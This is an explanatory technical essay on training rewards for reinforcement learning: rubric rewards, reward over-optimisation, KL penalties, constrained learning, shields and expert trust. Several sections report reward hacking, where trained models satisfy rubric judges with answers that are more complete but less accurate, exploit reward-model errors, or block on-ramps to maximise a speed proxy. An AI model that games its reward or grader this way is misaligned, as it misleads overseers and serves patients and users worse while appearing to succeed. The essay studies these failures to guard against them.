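### Rubrics as training rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train a model as well as to test it. For each of about 20,000 medical questions, a language model wrote a list of criteria based on a reference answer. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each new answer against these criteria. In the simpler version, it judged which criteria the answer met, and the reward was the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional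 ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. In the version that worked best, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single grade.

One of their examples is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The reference answer is about 150 milliequivalents over four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. An answer that recommended ten times that dose but met every other criterion would still score 4.3/5.3, or 81%, because in a weighted sum even an essential criterion is only a soft constraint.

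Rubric training improved HealthBench scores by up to 31%, in relative terms, over rewards based on a single overall grade without a rubric. To compare physicians' rubrics with those written by models, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall grade from the judge | 23.9% |
| Overall grade, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
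| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

When a model turned a good answer into criteria, it seems to have kept most of what the physicians contributed. The weights mattered less, and in a separate test, removing the importance labels raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%.

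GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and in the main HealthBench comparison, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini grades highly. The rubric-trained model also scored 7% higher, in relative terms, on a multiple-choice science test, where this is less of a concern.

### Pushing too hard on a learned reward

Suppose the true quality of an answer of x hundred words is 4x − x², which is highest at 200 words. The judges favour longer answers, adding 2 points per hundred words, so the reward model learns 6x − x², which is highest at 300 words. In what researchers call over-optimisation, training then lengthens the answers from 200 to 300 words, and the reward rises from 8 to 9 while true quality falls from 4 to 3.

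In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured reward model overoptimisation in an artificial setting. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges and labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models. The researchers then optimised a policy against the smaller models, scored the results with the gold model, and measured the amount of optimisation by the divergence K between the new policy and the original. The gold score first rose in proportion to √K, then levelled off or fell. When the policy picked the best of many sampled answers, the gold score followed √K(α − β√K) for constants α and β, which peaks at √K = α/(2β).

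An imperfect reward doesn't always produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that adds the same constant to every score still ranks all answers correctly and can't cause a decline. The risk comes from errors that favour some kinds of answers over others.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much extra data helps. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

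$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

They prove this in a simplified model and confirm it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. More data helps very slowly, since going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, by only 12%. The formula also implies that the distance developers let a policy move from its starting point should grow only in proportion to log M.

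Even this is a favourable case, because the gold model that labels the data also defines true quality. Aouad and colleagues add random noise to some labels but no systematic bias, such as a preference for long answers.

### When models learn to satisfy the rubric

Models can also over-optimise against rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and had three leading models from different companies recheck the results. In medicine, all three rejected 39% of the weak judge's newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. A typical mistake was to credit an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

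The HealthBench score of the model trained with a weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with a stronger judge kept improving. Judges using the rubric preferred the stronger-judge model's answers to the original model's, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. Training had made the stronger-judge model's answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

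*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a starker case in clinical consultation. Training raised rubric coverage by 5 percentage points but lowered the appropriateness of the answers by 28, to less than half its original level. Two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. The measured loss was smaller with a judge from the same model family as the training judge, as one would expect if the two share errors.

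Rubrics written by experts can miss serious mistakes too. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted a single medical error into otherwise unchanged answers. In 80% of their reviews, clinicians judged that the error would change diagnosis or treatment. Yet on HealthBench and two similar tests, the most common result was an unchanged score. HealthBench's rubrics scored the original answer higher than the altered one in most pairs for only 3 of 13 types of error. Clinicians firmly agreed that wrong doses matter, but these were among the hardest errors to catch because a physician writing a rubric can't list every wrong number in advance.

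### Remedies

A common remedy is to train several reward models and use their lowest score, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose five models score a familiar answer between 2.9 and 3.1 and a strange one between 1 and 7. The lowest scores are 2.9 and 1, so training does not push the policy toward the strange answer. This works where comparisons are scarce, much as inverse reward design helps an agent avoid lava that its designer did not anticipate. But if all five models learned from judges who prefer long answers, they will all give long answers similarly high scores, and the penalty will be close to zero.

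Collecting new human feedback as the policy changes fills some of these gaps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining on such feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less. Developers can also limit how far a policy departs from a reference policy. This reduces the damage but does not correct the reward.

Several remedies are specific to rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the policy isn't always optimising the same list. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality fall while the total score rises. They compare answers on each aspect separately, so that an aspect with many criteria doesn't dominate, and use overall preferences to add missing aspects. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training.

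Checking facts against outside sources comes closest to an answer key. When Farrow and colleagues had a program search for evidence on each claim, it caught about 78% of a sample of inserted errors that the rubrics had missed. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of the flagged claims were mistakes.

### Elicited priors and calibration for values

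Calibration carries over to the factual parts of a rubric. A developer could test physicians on doses and drug interactions with known answers, and rely on the best performers for those criteria. A good score would not qualify them to decide how blunt or reassuring to be with a patient. Reward models can also be calibrated, meaning that when a model predicts judges will choose an answer 73% of the time, they do. This shows that the model predicts the judges well, including their biases.

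Elicited priors are most useful for estimating the size of a suspected bias. In the earlier example, the short answer trailed by 0.5 and was 300 words shorter. Suppose an expert on labelling uses experiments that varied only length to estimate that the judges' preference for longer answers adds 0.5 per hundred words, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Correcting for this gives the short answer a lead of −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so it is better with a probability of about 95%. The result depends heavily on her estimate, because the original choices contain no information about the bias.

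The reassurance that enough data will eventually correct an expert's mistake doesn't carry over to value models, at least when the other judges share the mistake. The best available substitute for a sound random sample is a small set of randomly chosen pairs that a varied panel judges slowly, after checking the facts and hearing the arguments. Developers could score ordinary labellers and the reward model on how well they predict the panel's verdicts. The panel's members could still share an error, but probably not one caused by haste or misreading.

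Researchers do not yet seem to have applied inverse reward design to physicians' rubrics. If they did, a rubric that doesn't mention a hundredfold overdose would count as no evidence about overdoses rather than as permission for them, and a cautious policy would avoid unusual doses or ask a physician about them. The method would need a prior over what physicians care about but didn't write down, and physicians would have to supply much of it.

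## Expert constraints on learned policies

Physicians who can't list every wrong dose in a rubric can still constrain a policy trained on the resulting reward. They can keep the policy close to one they already trust, cap the average harm it may cause, or forbid certain actions.

### A trusted policy as a prior

Let p(a) be the probability that a trusted reference policy takes action a, and r(a) the estimated reward. The reference might be the usual practice of experienced doctors or, for a chatbot, the language model before reward training. Developers often look for the policy q that maximises

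$$\sum_a q(a)\,r(a) \;-\; b\sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p. It is zero when the policies match and grows as q favours actions that p rarely takes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the penalty, which is that a policy trained on the learned reward alone may exploit its errors. The best policy is

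$$q^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(a)\,e^{r(a)/b}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. The objective equals b log Z minus b times the divergence of q from q\*. The first part doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when q is q\*.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/b) is the evidence, and the new policy is the posterior. Halving b has the same effect as counting the reward twice. Without the penalty, the best chatbot would give only its highest-scoring answer, even if the reward were perfect. But Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian interpretation offers little help in choosing b. The formula also does not measure how reliable the reward is.

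Suppose the reference policy chooses among three actions with probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and their estimated rewards are 1, 1.2 and 5. The first two estimates are right, but the third action's true reward is −5.

| Policy | First action | Second action | Third action | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 39% | 1% | 1.02 |
| b = 2 | 54% | 39% | 7% | 0.68 |
| b = 1 | 37% | 29% | 34% | −0.96 |
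| b = 0.5 | 2% | 2% | 96% | −4.77 |

An error of size e in an action's reward multiplies that action's odds against any other by exp(e/b). The error here is 10, so it multiplies the odds by about 150 when b is 2 and by almost 500 million when b is 0.5. A soft constraint of this kind fails when the error is large compared with b. A hard constraint sets the third action's reference probability to zero, so the policy never takes that action, whatever its estimated reward. The action would be excluded even if the estimate of 5 were right and the expert were wrong.

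Developers sometimes reset the reference to the trained policy and train again. According to the formula, this counts the same reward twice. With b at 1, the third action's probability would rise from 34% after the first round to 96% after the second. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that, in general, k rounds should give the same policy as one round with b/k. In its experiments, the reward model's scores roughly followed this prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than in a single round. The formula describes the best policy under the estimated reward, but real training can stop at a policy with a higher true reward.

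### Errors that a penalty can't contain

A chatbot can choose among an enormous number of answers, so the size of even the rarest reward errors matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size.

Suppose one answer in a million gets an undeserved reward of 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains 10 points on average, with a divergence from the reference policy of about 0.08. If one answer in a trillion gets an undeserved reward of a million, a policy that gives such answers once in 100,000 replies also gains 10 points on average, with a divergence of about 0.00015. A policy can therefore earn a high reward while staying almost identical to the reference and being no more useful.

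The penalty works much better if the errors are light-tailed, like those of a normal distribution, and unrelated to true quality. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to be light-tailed. But the larger had only 7 billion parameters, and the researchers think errors in practice probably depend on true quality.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score well with a judge model, using penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight, meaning that the policy scored well without doing what its designers wanted. As in the earlier studies of reward over-optimisation, the penalty didn't make the reward a better guide to quality.

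### Small changes that add up

The usual penalty compares the learned policy with a reference policy one decision at a time. In a type 1 diabetes simulator, the learned policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference at each step, which keeps the penalty low but lets the patient's blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead penalise differences in how often the two policies reach each situation. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster when a policy often reaches situations that the reference rarely does. They tested both changes with faulty rewards, or proxies. In a traffic simulator, for example, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic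 moving freely but left the cars behind them waiting indefinitely.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

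The figures are true rewards, so higher is better. Every penalty prevented disaster, but in the pandemic and diabetes simulators the usual penalty left the policy no better than the reference. For each kind of penalty, the results use the weight that scored best on the true reward, which a real developer wouldn't know.

For the chi-squared penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues derive a weight of

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

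where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy and r is its correlation with the true reward, both measured on the reference policy's behaviour. The weight is 0.44σ if r is 0.9 and 0.80σ if r is 0.6. An expert would usually have to estimate r, and she could easily get it wrong. In the three-action example, the estimated and true rewards match perfectly on the first two actions, which make up 99% of the reference policy's behaviour. Including the third lowers the correlation to −0.92, and the theory requires it to be positive.

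Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst true reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. This resembles the robot that avoided lava because its designer had never mentioned it. The method improved on Laidlaw and colleagues' in the worst case and was competitive on the true reward, though they acknowledge that planning for the worst can make a policy too cautious. In a second version, an expert rules out far-fetched rewards by listing the features that could matter, such as commute time and acceleration. This version lost some of its advantage when the true reward depended on features missing from the list.

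### When the reference policy is the problem

A penalty for departing from a reference policy also preserves that policy's mistakes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the dilemma for a developer who has only a weak reference. A strong penalty keeps the new policy weak, while a light one lets it exploit the reward's errors. In Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic simulator, even the best penalty produced only about a fifth of the improvement that training on the true reward did.

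Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, measured a clear loss when they trained a tiny network on single-digit multiplication with a checker that rewarded both the right answer to each problem and one wrong answer. Under the formula for q\*, two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference policy, so the penalty preserves the reference's mix of right and wrong answers among those the checker accepts.

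When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training with little or no penalty gave 97.8% accuracy, because the other problems taught the network to avoid those answers. Raising the penalty b to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy to 82.1%. The penalty could have helped if training had been making the mix worse, as it did in some runs where the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem.

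### Limits on average cost

An expert who has no good policy to imitate may still know how much harm is acceptable. In constrained reinforcement learning, she supplies a measure of cost, such as collisions, and a limit d on its average. The usual method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts the multiplier λ after every round of training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\big)$$

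Here C is the measured cost and η is a step size. The multiplier rises while C is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, which earns 10 per trip and causes 4 collisions per 100 trips, or a slow route, which earns 6 and causes none. The limit is 1 collision per 100 trips, and η is 0.1. With λ at 0, the robot always takes the fast route, so λ rises by 0.3 per round. After four rounds λ is 1.2, the fast route is worth 10 − 4 × 1.2 = 5.2, and the robot switches to the slow one. λ then falls by 0.1 per round until the fast route scores higher again. If the robot settles ties in favour of the slow route, it eventually takes the fast one in every fourth round, averaging exactly 1 collision per 100 trips and a reward of 7 per trip.

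The designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty in advance, as she would with a fixed one. She can also tell from the multiplier how much the limit reduces the average reward. The multiplier hovers around 1, so allowing one more collision per 100 trips would raise the average reward by about 1. But the robot broke the limit in each of the first four rounds, and even afterwards the limit holds only on average. On any single trip, a high reward can still outweigh the penalty.

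If the robot's sensors miss half the collisions, it will take the fast route half the time and cause 2 collisions per 100 trips while appearing to cause 1. If the expert needlessly sets the limit at zero, the average reward drops from 7 to 6. Laidlaw and colleagues rightly object that constrained learning merely replaces the problem of designing a reward with that of specifying constraints, but an expert may find it easier to say how many collisions are too many than to weigh collisions against delivery times.

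### Shields

A shield is a program that checks actions before the policy carries them out and blocks those that could lead to a forbidden outcome. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) ask the expert for a rule and a simplified model of the environment. The rule is written in a formal language and might require that a valve, once open, stay open for at least three seconds. The model must include everything the real environment might do. An algorithm then solves a game between the policy and the environment to find the states from which the policy can always avoid breaking the rule. The shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the policy chooses it.

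A shield must look more than one step ahead. Suppose a car drives toward a cliff at 3 metres per second and can slow down by 1 metre per second each second. If it starts braking now, it travels 2 + 1 = 3 more metres before it stops. If it first keeps its speed for a second, it travels 3 + 3 = 6 metres. With 4 metres left, the shield must therefore stop the car from keeping its speed, even though the car would still be on the road a second later.

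If the road is icy and the brakes are half as effective, stopping takes 2.5 + 2 + 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5 metres, so a shield designed for dry roads would let the car go over the cliff. If the expert assumes ice everywhere, the shield will be safe, but it will make the car brake more than 4 metres too early on a dry road. The shield enforces her model exactly, so its guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

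Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) describe a shield that learns part of its model in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The expert states which outcomes each action can have, and the shield estimates their probabilities as the policy explores. Suppose the data so far put the risk of an action between 10% and 30%, and the expert allows at most 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% estimate and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and allows it.

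A robust shield can prevent the exploration that would show it is too strict. Suppose an action's true risk is 15%. The policy would need about 740 tries to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 20%, using Hoeffding's inequality, one of the methods Brorholt and colleagues use to set these ranges. About 110 of those tries would end badly. A robust shield prevents those failures, but it may keep blocking an action that the expert would have allowed. An optimistic shield allows faster learning but also some of those failures.

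The expert's mistakes about which outcomes are possible are harder to correct. If she leaves out a possible outcome, the model gives it a probability of zero, and its estimate stays at zero. The shield also does not account for risks that the policy has already taken. If it allows a 1% risk of an accident on each of 100 independent occasions, the chance of at least one accident is about 63%.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns that a shielded policy may become too cautious because it never experiences some situations. The survey suggests using a shield early in training and gradually lifting it as the policy becomes safe. *ProSh* (2025) combines a shield with a cost limit. It adjusts the policy's action probabilities before choosing an action, so that the policy stays within the limit while it explores. Errors in its learned cost estimates weaken this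 protection.

### Learning when to trust an expert

A designer who uses a fixed penalty or ban decides in advance how much the expert's judgment counts, but a learner could instead work this out from experience. *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) studies this in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. The learner sees an expert's rewards but not her actions.

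Their learner uses Thompson sampling. It draws one possible world from its posterior, takes the action that would be best in that world, and updates on the result. Its regret is the total reward it loses compared with always taking the best action. If it first learns from the expert's results, its expected regret over T rounds is at most

$$C\sqrt{T\,(H - I)}$$

where H measures the learner's initial uncertainty about which action is best, I is the amount by which the expert's results are expected to reduce it, and C is a constant. If 50 actions are equally likely to be best, H is log 50 = 3.9. If the expert's results always narrow these down to 5 equally likely ones, H − I is log 5 = 1.6, and the limit on regret falls by 36%.

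Seeing an expert's results doesn't help a learner find the best slot machine if the best machine pays out in the same way whichever one it is. In simulations of this case with 500 possible worlds, the expert's results didn't reduce regret. When the best action had an unmistakable payout, five of the expert's results were enough to eliminate regret. In less extreme cases, a learner that chose the more informative source at each step had 8% to 12% less regret after 2,000 steps than learners that used only one source.

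These experts always took the best action. The researchers also simulated an expert who did so half the time and chose at random otherwise. Regret stayed high for a learner that trusted her completely. Another learner kept a prior over how often she takes each action and used her results to update both that prior and its beliefs about the world. It inferred that her results were a poor guide and relied on its own experience.

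This safeguard assumes that the expert's behaviour doesn't change, that she can't invent results, and that the learner has a correct model of how its observations arise. If those observations are biased, the same method could lead the learner to discount a good expert, as a robust prior does when the data mislead.

### An optimiser trained on bad advice

*In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (Blumer, Martinelli and Kaski, 2026) trains a neural network to estimate how reliable advice is while it searches for the best of a few hundred options. The training problems are artificial, and in each one a simulated expert scores every option. HAPBO, the method that used one sentence from a neuroscientist, instead set the trust level in advance.

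Some of the simulated experts see only part of the relevant information, while others misjudge the importance of real factors or pay attention to irrelevant ones. The program then distorts many of their scores further with random noise, a constant shift, a smooth bias, errors confined to one region, or occasional scores that are completely wrong. On a new problem, the network compares the experts' advice with the results it has measured so far.

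In one test, the goal was to find the wing shape with the most lift relative to drag. Good advice came from a cheaper simulator of the same quantity, and misleading advice considered lift alone. The table shows the total regret over 30 trials, where lower is better:

| Method | Good advice | Misleading advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on simulated biases (two versions) | 0.01 to 0.02 | 3.6 to 4.3 |
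| Standard method with a fixed schedule of trust (two versions) | 0.10 to 0.11 | 7.8 to 8.2 |
| Always follow the advice | 0.02 | 24.2 |
| Random search | 12.7 | 12.7 |

Following the misleading advice was about twice as bad as choosing at random. The trained network stopped following it within a few trials and had about half the regret of the standard method, which reduces the advice's influence on a fixed schedule whether or not the advice is good. Without distorted advice in training, one version's regret with misleading advice rose from 3.6 to 10.4. A network trained on overly reliable advice did as badly as one that always follows the advice.

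The network performed worse with types of bad advice that it hadn't been trained on. In a test where the scores varied smoothly but ranked the options wrongly across the whole range, methods that relied heavily on advice searched in the wrong places. Designers of such a system therefore need to know how their experts tend to go wrong. The advice in these tests came from formulas and simulators, so we don't yet know how well the network would handle a person's advice, which may change during the search.

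### Choosing between soft and hard constraints

Suppose an expert wants to ban the third action in the opening example, and c is the probability that she is right about its true reward being −5 and not 5. With the ban, the best remaining action earns 1.2. Without it, a policy that takes the third action earns 3.8 more if she is wrong and 6.2 less if she is right. The ban is worthwhile if

$$6.2\,c > 3.8\,(1-c)$$

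which means that c must be above 38%. If the possible harm is −500, the ban is worthwhile whenever c is above about 0.8%. An expert doesn't have to be very reliable to justify a ban on something that could be catastrophic.

A soft constraint would be a poor substitute there. As long as the third action has the highest estimated reward, no value of b lowers its probability below the 1% it has in the reference policy. A 1% chance of losing 500 reduces the average reward by 5 per decision, which is more than the reward from either of the other actions.

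A hard constraint bans an action, so the policy never collects evidence that the ban is mistaken. A mistaken ban therefore stays until someone tests the action elsewhere, such as in a simulator or a supervised trial. With a soft constraint, the policy still tries the disputed action occasionally, and good measurements of the results can correct the expert. Hard constraints are therefore best for a small number of rules that experts understand well and whose violation would do serious harm. Soft constraints are better when the expert knows a lot but could easily be wrong about a particular case.

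A policy can have both hard and soft constraints. Banning the third action and using b = 1 for the other two gives them probabilities of 56% and 44%, with an average true reward of 1.09, slightly better than the reference policy's 1.02. For an insulin pump, a maximum dose would make a good hard constraint, because an overdose can kill and doctors understand how insulin lowers blood sugar. A doctor's usual dose for a given reading would work better as a soft constraint, since patients differ and reliable measurements may show that a particular patient needs more.
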